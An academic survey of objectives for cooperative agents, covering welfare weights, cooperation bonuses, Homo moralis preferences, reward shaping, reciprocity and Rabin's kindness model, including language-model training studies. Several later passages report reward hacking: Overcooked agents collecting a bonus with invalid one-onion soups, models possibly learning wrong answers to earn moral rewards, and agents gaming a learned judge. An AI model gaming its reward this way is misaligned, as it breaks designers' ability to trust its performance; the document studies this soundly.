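Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied whether a welfare weight helps agents learn to reach the better equilibrium in an assurance game. In a Stag Hunt, two players can hunt a stag together for 2 each or forage for a safe 1, and a player who hunts alone gets less than 1. If hunting alone pays −2, a selfish player will hunt only if it is at least 75 percent sure that its partner will too. With w = 1/2, a player also counts what its partner would lose by hunting alone, so it will hunt if it is at least 37.5 percent sure. They prove that raising either player's weight enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. If one player's weight is high enough, joint hunting is the only outcome that learning leads to.

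In the two-player experiments, giving one agent a welfare weight of 1/2 helped almost as much as giving it to both. In larger groups, the results depended on who played with whom. When four agents each played only with a fifth at the centre, giving the central agent the weight greatly improved coordination. When all five played with one another, giving one agent the weight had little effect. In a game where five agents choose how much effort to make and the lowest effort determines the result, coordination stayed poor even when all of them had the weight.

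Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained agents in Markov games on a five-by-five grid. In one game, a plant is worth 1 point, a stag is worth 5 points to each agent if both reach it together, and an agent that reaches the stag alone loses points. Giving one agent a welfare weight helped little. The stag moves towards the nearest agent, so agents exploring at random usually meet it alone and learn to avoid it. In another game, a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, and a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. Giving one agent a welfare weight did help in this game, because once that agent waits for plants to mature, its partner easily learns to wait too.

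In Stag Hunts, an agent that gives weight to the other's payoff can raise its own, so these results concern cooperation that benefits the cooperator. In the running game, by contrast, an agent with a weight above 1/4 would get 0 if its partner were selfish.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine a welfare weight with a concern for equality. For two agents with positive rewards, their objective is

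U_i = ((1 − w)·R_i^ρ + w·R_j^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R_i and R_j are the rewards each agent collects from now on. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary welfare-weight objective. Lower values of ρ give more importance to whichever agent has less.

They trained pairs of agents for 50,000 episodes in a hard version of Cleanup, where attempts to clean failed half the time. After searching over settings, they chose w = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2. The table shows the results of ten runs for each method.

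| Objective | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Total reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare weight and fairness | 9 | 0.31 |
| Shared team reward | 0 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 0.14 |
| Own reward only | 0 | 0.12 |

Pairs with a shared team reward cleaned almost as often in total, but one agent did all the work. In further tests, a higher welfare weight increased cleaning, while a stronger concern for equality divided the cleaning more evenly without increasing it. When the welfare weight was extremely high, both equality and the sharing of work collapsed. Wei and colleagues also report the highest total in Harvest, 0.72 against 0.58 for the team reward, but this result comes from a single random seed.

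Adding the same amount to every payoff can change which action this formula favors, a weakness that these experiments do not reveal. In the running game with the same settings, a lone cooperator scores 0.67 and mutual defection scores 1, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium despite the large weight on the partner. If every payoff were 1 higher, a lone cooperator would score about 3.25 and mutual defection would score 2, so cooperation would be dominant. An equal bonus for everyone changes no choices under an ordinary welfare weight or inequity aversion. A designer using this objective therefore has to decide what counts as a payoff of zero.

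### Caring about the other agent's total utility

So far each agent has cared about the other's material payoff. It might instead care about how well the other does by the other's own standards, including the satisfaction the other gets from helping. *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) gives the example of a couple at dinner. If one enjoys the meal, the other is happier, which makes the first happier still, and so on without end.

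The regress has a solution if each round adds less than the one before. Suppose U_i = r_i + w·U_j and U_j = r_j + w·U_i. Substituting the second equation into the first gives U_i = r_i + w·r_j + w²·U_i, so

U_i = (r_i + w·r_j)/(1 − w²)

For w between −1 and 1, the denominator is positive, so the agent ranks outcomes as if it maximized r_i + w·r_j. In the running game, it cooperates when w exceeds 1/3. This threshold is equivalent to the earlier one, but the number differs because the agent's own payoff now has a weight of 1 instead of 1 − w. At w = 0.5, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each agent and mutual defection is worth 2.

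Outside this range the formula gives absurd results. At w = 1 there is usually no solution. At w = 2 the denominator is −3, so mutual cooperation is worth −3 and mutual defection −1. Defection becomes dominant even though each agent is meant to care more about the other than about itself. Simon and colleagues avoid this by requiring that each agent's weights on its own payoff and on the other's utility add up to 1, and that at least one agent give some weight to its own payoff.

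The larger the group, the less weight agents can put on one another's utility. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, uses the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to study when such a system gives everyone a well-defined utility. If each of n agents puts the same positive weight w on every other agent's utility, w must be less than 1/(n − 1), or 1/6 for seven agents. The effective weight on others' payoffs can be higher than w, because the utilities each agent values also depend on other agents' utilities. With seven agents and w = 0.1, each in effect puts a weight of 0.2 on every other agent's payoff. To count others' payoffs half as much as their own, which is the ratio at the lower end of the estimate for Cleanup, the agents would need w = 1/7, close to the limit of 1/6.

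The decision analysts Bell and Keeney object that making one person's utility depend on another's counts the same benefit twice, once when a person enjoys something and again when others enjoy that person's enjoyment. Simon and colleagues reply that solving the utility equations directly avoids an endless sum of such enjoyment. This makes the utilities well defined, but a designer of two agents has little reason to use them, since putting a weight on material payoffs produces the same choices with less risk of error.

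### Exploited altruists and the altruists' dilemma

A welfare weight above 1/4 makes an agent cooperate with everyone, including partners that never cooperate. A selfish partner that learns by trial and error will find that it gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so it has no reason to change. The altruist has no reason to change either, because at w = 0.3 it scores 1.2 by cooperating with a defector and only 1 by defecting, even though cooperating gives it a material payoff of 0. Du and colleagues argue that agents meeting strangers need to cooperate with like-minded partners while resisting exploitation by others, and a fixed weight cannot do both. A designer could make the weight depend on how the partner behaves, as theories of reciprocity do.

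Whether exploitation is a failure depends on whose welfare the designer counts. The two agents' payoffs add up to 4 when one exploits the other and to 2 when both defect, so someone who cares only about the total would still want the altruist to cooperate, but the altruist's owner probably would not. A smaller weight limits the owner's losses. For example, an agent with w = 0.3 gives up 1 unit of its own payoff only if its partner gains more than 2.33.

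Very large weights cause trouble even when nobody is selfish. Suppose we swap the two players' payoffs in every cell of the running game and rename the acts, so that cooperating becomes keeping and defecting becomes giving:

| | Keep | Give |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |
| Give | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |

Giving now takes 3 from the giver and adds 1 to the other player's payoff. Two selfish players both keep, and each gets 3. A pure altruist, with w = 1, considers only the other player's payoff, which is always 1 higher if the altruist gives. Two pure altruists therefore both give, and each gets 1. Their altruism alone creates this Prisoner's Dilemma, since each wants the other's payoff to be as high as possible, yet both payoffs would have been higher if both had kept.

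An agent makes this mistake when w exceeds 3/4, since giving changes its objective by −3(1 − w) + w = 4w − 3. Weights between 1/4 and 3/4 lead to the better result in both games, but other games have other thresholds. Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend a weight of no more than 1/2, because such an agent reduces its own payoff only when the total rises. If two agents instead care about each other's total utility, with w between 0 and 1, each still counts its own payoff more heavily than the other's, so neither will make a gift that lowers its own payoff by more than it raises the other's.

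### Welfare or cooperation

An agent with a large enough welfare weight passes tests that remove the rewards of cooperating. It cooperates even in the last round, when nobody is watching, or with a partner that cannot retaliate. But it values cooperation only as a means to the payoffs, which it values for their own sake.

A different test distinguishes valuing a partner's payoff from valuing cooperation itself. Suppose an agent with w = 0.3 plays the running example against a cooperator, and can also pay 0.5 to raise its partner's payoff to 3 if it would otherwise be lower. If the agent cooperates, both get 3 and its objective is 3, so paying would not help its partner. If it defects and pays, it gets 3.5, its partner gets 3, and its objective is 3.35, so it will defect and compensate its partner. An agent that valued its own cooperative act highly enough would cooperate anyway.

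A defender of welfare weights can reply that the agent has done nothing wrong, because its partner is no worse off than under mutual cooperation and the agent is better off. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worthwhile because the cooperator gives up 1 so that someone else gains 3, and there is little reason to want cooperation that benefits nobody. A welfare weight can also take account of outsiders. If two sellers could each gain 2 by fixing prices while their customers lost 6, sellers that gave everyone's payoff equal weight would refuse, while sellers that valued cooperating with each other might agree to it.

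This reply is strong when the agent can tell how its acts affect everyone's payoffs, but often it cannot. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that where an agent has little influence on others, including their rewards in its objective mostly adds noise and slows learning, and Wei and colleagues report the same limitation. The agent's partner also bears a risk. In the example above, the partner gets 3 only if the payment arrives, and an agent that recalculates each time will defect whenever it overestimates what the compensation is worth. A partner that has to plan around the agent's behaviour may prefer an agent that simply cooperates.

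## Rewarding the cooperative act

A designer who wants an agent that simply cooperates can add an act-based term to its objective, which rewards or penalizes the act itself. In the simplest version the agent maximizes

U_i = r_i + b·c_i

where r_i is its material payoff, b is the size of the bonus, and c_i is 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects.

### Two kinds of bonus

With b = 1.5, the row player's objective in the running game looks like this:

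| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's material payoff by 1 whatever its partner does, so cooperation is the dominant strategy once the reward b for cooperating exceeds 1. Like an agent with a welfare weight above 1/4, the agent then cooperates even with partners that always defect, and gets a material payoff of 0 against them.

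Unlike a welfare weight, the bonus doesn't depend on how much the partner gains. An agent with b = 1.5 will give up 1 to bring its partner 0.01, but won't give up 2 to bring it 300. But the bonus does make the agent value cooperation as more than a means to its partner's payoff. The agent with w = 0.3 that could defect and then compensate its partner scored 3.35 by doing so and 3 by cooperating, so adding a bonus of more than 0.35 to its welfare weight would make it cooperate.

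To protect the agent from exploitation, the designer can pay the bonus only when both players cooperate:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + b | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

If the bonus b exceeds 1 for both players, this is an assurance game. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate with probability q loses 1 by cooperating and gains qb on average, so it cooperates if q is above 1/b. This threshold is 50 percent at b = 2 and 20 percent at b = 5. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium however large the bonus is, because an agent that cooperates alone never receives it. Two agents that learn by gradient ascent with b = 2 will end up cooperating if both start by cooperating with probability 0.6, and defecting if both start at 0.4.

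A penalty of b for defecting against a cooperator leads to the same choices, since it changes the payoff gap between the two acts by the same amount in each column.

### Why ordinary reward shaping will not do

Engineers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. An agent rewarded only for goals learns soccer slowly, so engineers might also reward it for moving the ball forward. In potential-based shaping, the best-understood form, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the agent receives a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′, where γ is its discount factor.

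Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a Markov game unchanged. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and the designer gives a potential of 10 to the state in which both have just cooperated and 0 to every other state. With γ = 0.9, an agent earns 9 on entering that state. At the next step the formula subtracts 10, which is worth 9 when discounted to the time of entry, so the two amounts cancel whatever the agents do next. Over a whole run, every potential cancels except that of the starting state, which no policy can affect.

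Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also proved the converse, that any shaping term without this form changes the equilibria of some game. Engineers value the guarantee that equilibria stay the same because they usually want faster learning, not a different goal. *ARMS* (2026), a method for shaping rewards automatically, makes unchanged equilibria part of its framework. A designer who gives cooperation final value needs to change the equilibria. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, so a term that preserves the equilibria cannot make cooperation one of them.

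Shaping can still affect which equilibrium agents reach when there are several. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where one agent can either take a safe option worth 9 or move both agents to a state where each chooses an action, earning 10 if the actions match and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, Q-learning agents learned to match 72 percent of the time. They always learned to match when given helpful potentials. When the potentials favoured a mismatch, they always settled on the safe option instead, which is also an equilibrium. Agents learned to mismatch only when the researchers gave fixed bonuses for entering certain states, including 30 for the mismatch.

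The two tools can therefore work together. A conditional bonus makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, and shaping can then help agents learn it. In a long repeated game, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, shaping alone might be enough, but the agents would still cooperate as a means to their own payoff.

### Warm glow and symbolic utility

Economists have used act-based terms to explain why people give to charity. In a 1990 model, James Andreoni assumed that donors value their own consumption, the total the charity receives, and their own gift, which gives them a "warm glow". This warm-glow term explains why public funding does not fully replace private giving. If the government taxes a donor $10 and passes it to the charity, a donor who cares only about the total will give $10 less, while one who also enjoys giving will cut the gift by less.

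The same difference would appear in Cleanup. An agent rewarded only for the total number of apples everyone collects does just as well if another agent cleans the river. An agent with a warm glow gets extra reward for doing the cleaning itself, so a group of such agents might all clean when two would be enough.

Robert Nozick, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), gave a different account of why an act might matter apart from its consequences. An act has symbolic utility when it takes on some of the value of what it stands for. Cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma may stand for being a cooperative person, and someone who values being such a person then has a reason to cooperate beyond the material payoffs. Nozick added this value to the act's expected utility, weighted by how much it matters to the person.

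Nozick's symbolic utility depends on what an act stands for, which in turn depends on the alternatives and on what they would bring each player, so a fixed bonus for cooperating does not capture it. In the game with the acts "keep" and "give", the giver loses 3 and the other player gains only 1, even though giving sounds generous. If a designer added a bonus of more than 3 for giving, both agents would give, and each would get 1 instead of 3. Nozick's account avoids this mistake only if someone can say what each act stands for in each situation, and it gives no formula for doing so.

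### Acting as everyone should

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, do provide a formula. Their agent values an act partly by what would follow if everyone did the same, an idea they take from Kant's categorical imperative. If π(x, y) is the material payoff from playing x against y, *Homo moralis* maximizes

u(x, y) = (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x)

where κ, the degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. At κ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at κ = 1 it ignores what its partner actually does. At κ = 0.5 its objective in the running game is:

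| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1.5 |
| Defect | 2.5 | 1 |

The agent loses 1 by cooperating against its actual partner. But everyone would get 3 if all cooperated and 1 if all defected, a difference of 2. Cooperating therefore changes the objective by −(1 − κ) + 2κ = 3κ − 1, which is positive when κ is above 1/3. This change does not depend on what the partner does, so cooperation is dominant above the threshold, and the moral term works like an unconditional bonus of 3κ for cooperating.

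In other Prisoner's Dilemmas the change can be gradual. Alger and Weibull give an example where each player gets 5 from mutual cooperation and 3 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 7 and a lone cooperator gets 2. Agents with κ below 1/4 defect, those with κ above 2/3 cooperate, and those in between randomize. Two agents with κ = 1/2 each cooperate two-thirds of the time.

An advantage of *Homo moralis* preferences over a fixed bonus is that the designer does not have to label which acts are cooperative. In the game with "keep" and "give", everyone gets 3 if all keep and 1 if all give, so *Homo moralis* keeps at any κ, unlike a pure altruist.

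The formula works poorly when cooperation requires agents to do different things. Suppose two agents each get 2 if one cleans the river while the other picks apples, and 0 otherwise. Everyone would get 0 if all cleaned or all picked, but 1 on average if all tossed a coin to decide. An agent with κ = 1 therefore tosses a coin, even when it can see that its partner is already cleaning. Alger and Weibull handle games with distinct roles by letting each agent choose a plan for every role before it knows which one it will have. "Clean in role A, pick in role B" gives everyone 2 if all follow it, but someone has to assign the roles.

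They were asking which preferences would survive natural selection if nobody could observe anyone else's, not proposing the formula as a design. They found that the surviving κ equals a measure of how much more likely agents are to meet their own type than they would be by chance. This measure is 1/2 for siblings and 0 for randomly matched strangers. In one of their examples, it is about 0.2 for business graduates who often form partnerships with classmates, and with that κ they would still defect in the running game. A designer can choose a higher κ, but should not expect selection among randomly matched agents to maintain it.

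### Training language models on moral rewards

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a language model with about two billion parameters, small for its time, on the running game with exactly these payoffs. Each prompt showed the payoff table and both players' last moves, and called the acts "action1" and "action2" so that the model would not just recall what it had read about the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model trained for 1,000 episodes against either a second learning model or tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move.

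The researchers compared four rewards. The first was the agent's own payoff, and the second was the sum of both players' payoffs. The third, a "deontological" reward, was −3 if the agent defected against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The fourth combined this penalty with the agent's own payoff.

Against tit-for-tat, models trained on their own payoff learned to defect, and those trained on the sum of both players' payoffs learned to cooperate. Models trained with the deontological reward almost never defected against a cooperator. They also learned to cooperate in general, although the reward did not penalize defecting against a defector. Models trained with the combined reward cooperated about half the time across five runs, and also learned not to defect against a cooperator. This is roughly what we would expect from the assurance game, since defecting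 gains 1 but incurs a penalty of 3 after a partner cooperates, and gains 1 with no penalty after a partner defects.

The team then tested the models on four other games, with new names for the acts and a partner that moved at random. The deontological models still almost never defected after the partner cooperated, and mostly defected after it defected. The models trained on the sum of payoffs cooperated almost always, even in a game where defecting would have produced a higher total. Although they were trained on a welfare objective, they seem to have learned something closer to a preference for the cooperative act. Both lead to the same choices in the training game, so the reward there could not favor one over the other.

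Other checks suggest that the models partly learned about labels. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the models' behaviour changed, because they had learned to associate each label with its original meaning. The models also tended to repeat their trained pattern on unrelated prompts that used the same labels without any payoffs. During training, Tennant and colleagues also asked the models which act would achieve the highest score, but the moral rewards favoured a different answer. A model could earn those rewards by learning to answer the question wrongly, without coming to value cooperation in any sense.

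Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, taught GPT-4o the *Homo moralis* formula from worked examples. They generated 400 Prisoner's Dilemmas with different payoffs, in which one player moves first and the other responds. For each game, they computed the best strategy at κ = 0.5 and wrote out the reasoning. They trained a second copy on purely selfish choices. The table compares the models with human subjects from an earlier experiment. Its first two rows show averages over six Prisoner's Dilemmas. The researchers estimated κ and guilt (the aversion to being ahead) from choices in these six games and twelve others.

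| | Humans | GPT-4o | Selfish copy | *Homo moralis* copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Estimated κ | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Estimated guilt | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

GPT-4o already cooperated with cooperators almost every time, so we can learn little from the moral copy's high rate. A game with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10 is more informative. Two players who always cooperate get 45 each. If the first player cooperates and the second defects, they get 10 and 90, an average of 50 for someone equally likely to be in either role. Everyone therefore does better on average if players cooperate when they move first and defect when they move second, so *Homo moralis* should defect as the second player. The moral copy cooperated only 32 percent of the time in that role, while the original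 model did so 90 percent of the time. Describing the same preferences in the prompt did not make GPT-4o respond to payoffs in this way.

The formula did not transfer as well to other games. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get almost nothing if the other refuses. *Homo moralis* should accept any offer, because universal refusal would leave everyone worse off. The moral copy accepted only 49 percent of unequal offers, and 2 percent of the most unequal ones. Lu and colleagues also had the models set prices for two competing firms. When the prompt emphasized competition, the moral copy priced well below the level at which selfish firms would settle. The formula, applied to the firms' profits, implies prices above that level, since both firms would earn more if both charged more. The low prices would benefit customers, but they suggest that the model learned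 a broader idea of moral behaviour rather than this particular objective.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that both lines of research stay within game scenarios, and that the test games in Tennant's experiments are too similar to the training game to show that the values generalize. The pricing experiment goes somewhat beyond these games, but its results make the objection more serious because they count against the formula.

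### Deciding which acts count

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one act is already labelled "cooperate". In most environments, the designer has to choose which acts to label that way. In Cleanup, for instance, the designer would have to decide whether cooperation includes cleaning an almost spotless river, or staying out of the way while another agent cleans.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) labeled the cooperative act by hand in three business settings. Cooperating meant reporting earnings truthfully to a partner, respecting users' privacy when training a language model, or manufacturing a cleaning product safely. The study tested nine models, all now old, on a Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. Every model cooperated more when the game had a moral setting. The models' average cooperation rates ranged from 0 to 34 percent without one, and from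 7.9 percent (Qwen-3-235B) to 76.3 percent (GPT-4o-mini) with one.

The description of an act, as well as its payoff, therefore affected how these models acted. Designers should also consider the description, because the payoff table omits outsiders such as users and customers. Two firms that respect privacy might face the same payoffs as two that fix prices, so a rule that identifies cooperation from the table alone would reward both pairs.

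Act-based terms are easier to apply once somebody has defined the act. As Tennant and colleagues point out, an agent that tries to maximize the total payoff has to observe or estimate what others receive. An agent that must not betray a cooperator only has to remember its partner's last move.

### Collecting the bonus

A bonus that seems to reward cooperation can reward something else. Urgun and Gungor studied this in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), using Overcooked, a game in which two agents run a kitchen. In their layout, a counter separates the agents, so one has to pass ingredients to the other. Only a soup with three onions earns the task reward of 20. The game's built-in bonuses, meant to help agents learn, include 5 for picking up a cooked soup, whether or not it follows the recipe.

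Agents trained with these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. None followed the recipe, and 386 contained only one onion. The agents had learned to collect the bonus for handling soup without making it correctly.

Who received the bonus also mattered. The two agents earned an average task reward of 65.6 per episode when they shared each bonus equally, but 0.4 when the same bonuses went only to the agent that performed the act. In the second case, the agent that put the ingredients in the pot received the bonus, and the agent that passed them received nothing. A designer who rewards "the cooperative act" can easily overlook an agent that makes another agent's act possible.

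These agents shared a task, so the experiment did not involve a social dilemma. Agents that value cooperation for its own sake may also look for occasions to cooperate. In the running game, an agent with an unconditional bonus of 1.5 would rather let a defector exploit it than work alone, because being exploited gives it an objective value of 1.5 and a material payoff of 0, while working alone gives it 1. Two such agents could also keep passing an object back and forth if each pass counted as cooperation and reduced the passer's material payoff by less than 1.5.

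Replacing the bonus with a penalty for defecting removes this incentive. With a penalty of 1.5, cooperation is still dominant in the running example, but mutual cooperation is worth only its material payoff of 3 and being exploited is worth 0. The agent would therefore rather earn 1 alone than be exploited. However, a penalty also gives the agent a reason to avoid people who need its cooperation. If helping someone lowers its payoff by 5 and refusing lowers it by 1.5, the agent does best by staying where nobody can ask.

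### Conditions and judges

A designer can make these tricks less attractive by attaching conditions to the bonus. Giving the bonus only for mutual cooperation stops the agent from seeking out defectors, and giving it only when the partner benefits stops the agent from passing objects back and forth. The bonus could also depend on the partner's character, as in the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh's proposal that agents prefer to cooperate with like-minded agents, or on how kind the agent believes its partner to be.

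The more closely a bonus follows the partner's gain, however, the less it rewards the cooperative act itself. Suppose the designer gives a bonus of 1.5 when the partner gains 3 and reduces it in proportion when the partner gains less. The agent then receives 0.5 for each unit its partner gains, which is in effect a welfare weight. It no longer wastes effort on useless cooperation, but it may again prefer to defect and compensate its partner.

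Another approach is to look for loopholes and close them. Urgun and Gungor had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rewrite the Overcooked bonuses using a diagnostic tool that measured which acts a reward favoured. Penalizing invalid soups alone failed because the agents then earned nothing. Also sharing the credit for ingredients raised the task reward, and the final version averaged 87.2, compared with 37.3 when the same model worked without the tool. But the researchers had to build a separate diagnostic for each type of game and define which soups were valid.

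They could also choose the best bonus by checking how much task reward the agents earned. A designer who wants agents to cooperate even when it lowers their material payoffs can't rely on this check, because a low score might mean either that the bonus has failed or that it is working as intended. The designer could look at the group's total payoff instead, but choosing a bonus to maximize that total makes cooperation a means to welfare.

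A learned judge, trained on people's ratings of example behaviour, could replace the fixed definition and classify each new act as cooperative or not. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, propose combining such learned reward models with predefined moral rewards. A learned judge can recognize forms of cooperation that nobody thought to list, and could identify a one-onion soup as useless.

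However, training then rewards whatever the judge approves, including defection that looks like cooperation. Suppose the judge misses a share m of cooperative acts and wrongly approves a share e of defections. In the running game, cooperating raises the agent's expected bonus by b(1 − m − e) but lowers its material payoff by 1. With b = 1.5, the agent cooperates only if the two error rates add up to less than 1/3. The judge's error rates may start below this limit but exceed it as the agent learns which defections the judge approves. Raising b to 5 would allow combined errors of almost 80 percent, but an agent that valued cooperation that highly would rather be exploited, for a material payoff of 0, than earn 4 alone.

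## Reciprocity: concern that depends on what others do

An agent that places a large enough fixed weight on its partner's welfare keeps cooperating even when the partner exploits it. A designer can prevent this by making the weight depend on how the partner behaves. Economists developed such models to explain why people return kindness and take revenge even when doing so leaves them worse off and brings no later benefit.

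### Fixed and conditional concern

Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, distinguishes two ways of caring about others. People with interdependent preferences care about what others receive, regardless of how they came to receive it. Welfare weights and inequity aversion are examples. People with intrinsic reciprocity care more about those who treat them kindly and may want to harm those who treat them badly. Sobel contrasts both with instrumental reciprocity, where selfish people repay kindness because it benefits them later, as in a repeated game.

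In Sobel's main example, an executive called Paul loses his job after ten years and sabotages the company's files. If Paul were acting for future payoffs, we would expect less sabotage if he were older and had less of his career left. If he is reciprocating, his age should not matter, but he should do less damage if his boss had no choice but to fire him.

Experiments suggest that fixed concern is not enough to explain what people do. In one by James Cox, which Sobel describes, subjects received $10 each and chose how much to send to a partner, who got three times that amount and could send some back. In another version, the experimenters imposed the same transfers. Partners returned more when the sender had chosen the transfer, especially when it was large. If they had cared only about the final amounts, they would have returned the same in both versions.

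### When a changing weight is enough

Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, prove that a single formula can represent many such preferences. They take a game with two players and hold the second player's strategy fixed. The first player has ordinary preferences over outcomes, which give it an expected utility u₁ for each of its strategies, while the second player's expected utility is u₂. The first player also ranks its own strategies directly, and this ranking may change when the second player's strategy does. The main conditions are:

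- The ranking is complete and consistent, and has no sudden jumps as the probabilities in a strategy change.
- If the player prefers strategy A to B, it also prefers tossing a coin between A and C to tossing one between B and C.
- If two strategies give the other player the same expected utility, the player prefers the one that gives itself more.

The last condition implies that the player is indifferent between strategies that give both players the same expected utilities, so only u₁ and u₂ can matter. By the coin-toss condition and a theorem that John Harsanyi proved about social choice, the ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the two. The last condition also allows the weight on u₁ to be positive, so we can rescale it to 1. The player therefore maximizes

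V₁ = u₁ + a·u₂

where a can be positive, zero or negative. Because the proof holds the other player's strategy fixed, a can differ from one strategy to another. In the published version, *Tit for tat* (2006), it depends on the players' joint behaviour.

The last condition rules out some values a designer might want. If two acts had the same payoffs for both players, an agent with a bonus for the cooperative act would still prefer that act, and an agent that valued joint activity would still prefer working together. The theorem therefore covers agents that care only about payoffs, even if how much they care depends on the context.

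It also allows an agent to care more about an unkind partner. To exclude this, *A characterization of intrinsic reciprocity* (Segal and Sobel, 2008) adds a ranking of how nice the opponent's behaviour is and requires, roughly, that nicer behaviour makes the player more inclined to choose strategies that benefit the opponent, other things being equal. The weight then rises with niceness wherever the player's choices determine the weight uniquely, which they generally do not when there are only two acts.

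In the running game, a designer could produce reciprocal behaviour by rewriting the payoff table, for example by giving each agent the smaller of the two payoffs. Segal and Sobel show with a dinner that this does not always work. The cook chooses beef or pheasant and the guest brings red or white wine:

| | Red wine | White wine |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | 15, 30 | 9, 10 |
| Pheasant | 20, 20 | 10, 20 |

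Suppose a cook's weight on the guest's payoff is above 1/2 when the guest brings red wine and below −1/10 when the guest brings white. The cook will serve beef in both cases, as a favour with red and as a punishment with white. But if the guest tosses a coin to choose the wine and the cook's weight is 0, pheasant is better, by 15 to 12. No fixed payoff table can produce this pattern, because a dish that is best with each wine would also be best however the guest randomizes between them.

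### Two equilibria in the running game

Suppose agent i maximizes

U_i = r_i + α·r_j

where α now stands for the weight on the partner's payoff. The agent's own payoff counts fully here, so it needs a weight of at least 1/3 to cooperate. If α is 0.5 towards a partner that the agent expects to cooperate and 0 towards one that it expects to defect, its objective is:

| | Expects partner to cooperate | Expects partner to defect |
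|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4.5 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

If both agents have this objective, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. An agent that is unsure whether its partner will cooperate might scale its weight α with the probability that the partner will. If α is half that probability, the agent cooperates when the probability is above 2/3.

Like the conditional bonus, this objective protects the agent from a known defector, but it also makes the agent respond to how much its partner gains. The agent cooperates with a partner it expects to cooperate, even in the last round or in secret. It values that partner's payoff for its own sake, but only on a condition, as with Korsgaard's frying pan. It still does not value cooperation itself. Like an agent with a fixed welfare weight, it would rather defect and compensate its partner if doing so took little of its own payoff.

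### Psychological games and kindness

In these examples the agent's objective depends on what it expects as well as on what happens. *Psychological games and sequential rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) introduced psychological games to handle such cases. In these games, a player's payoff can depend on its beliefs about what others will do and on its beliefs about their beliefs. In equilibrium, all these beliefs are correct.

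Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, used this framework to model people who help those who help them and hurt those who hurt them. Rabin measures a player's kindness by comparing what it gives the other player with what it could have given, on the assumption that the other player does what it expects:

kindness = (payoff given − equitable payoff)/(highest payoff − lowest payoff)

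The equitable payoff is halfway between the highest and lowest payoffs the player could give the other player, leaving out options that would be worse for one of them and no better for the other. Lecture slides from Columbia University give an example with four options, which give the other player 9, 5, 1 or −1. The last option also gives the chooser less than any other, so it is left out, and the equitable payoff is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Dividing each option's difference from 5 by the full range of 10 gives kindness values of 0.4, 0, −0.4 and −0.6.

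In the running game, cooperating always has kindness 0.5 and defecting −0.5. In Rabin's model, as Segal and Sobel restate it, a player weights the partner's payoff by the partner's kindness divided by the range of payoffs the player could give the partner. Towards a cooperator, this weight is 0.5/3, or 1/6, which is below the threshold of 1/3, so the player defects and mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. If every payoff were a quarter as large, the range would be 0.75 and the weight 2/3, so mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium.

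This is an instance of Rabin's general result. When payoffs are small, the equilibria are roughly the outcomes where both players give each other as much as possible or both give as little as possible, but when payoffs are large, they are roughly the ordinary Nash equilibria. A designer who uses this formula therefore has to choose the units of reward carefully, because expressing the same payoffs in cents instead of dollars could end cooperation.

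The same outcome can be kind or unkind, depending on the alternatives. Suppose one player proposes how to divide 100 and expects the other to accept. If the only alternative was to offer 50, an offer of 20 is 15 below the midpoint of the two offers (35), and its kindness is −15/30 = −0.5. If the only alternative was to offer 10, the midpoint is 15 and the kindness of the same offer is 5/10 = 0.5.

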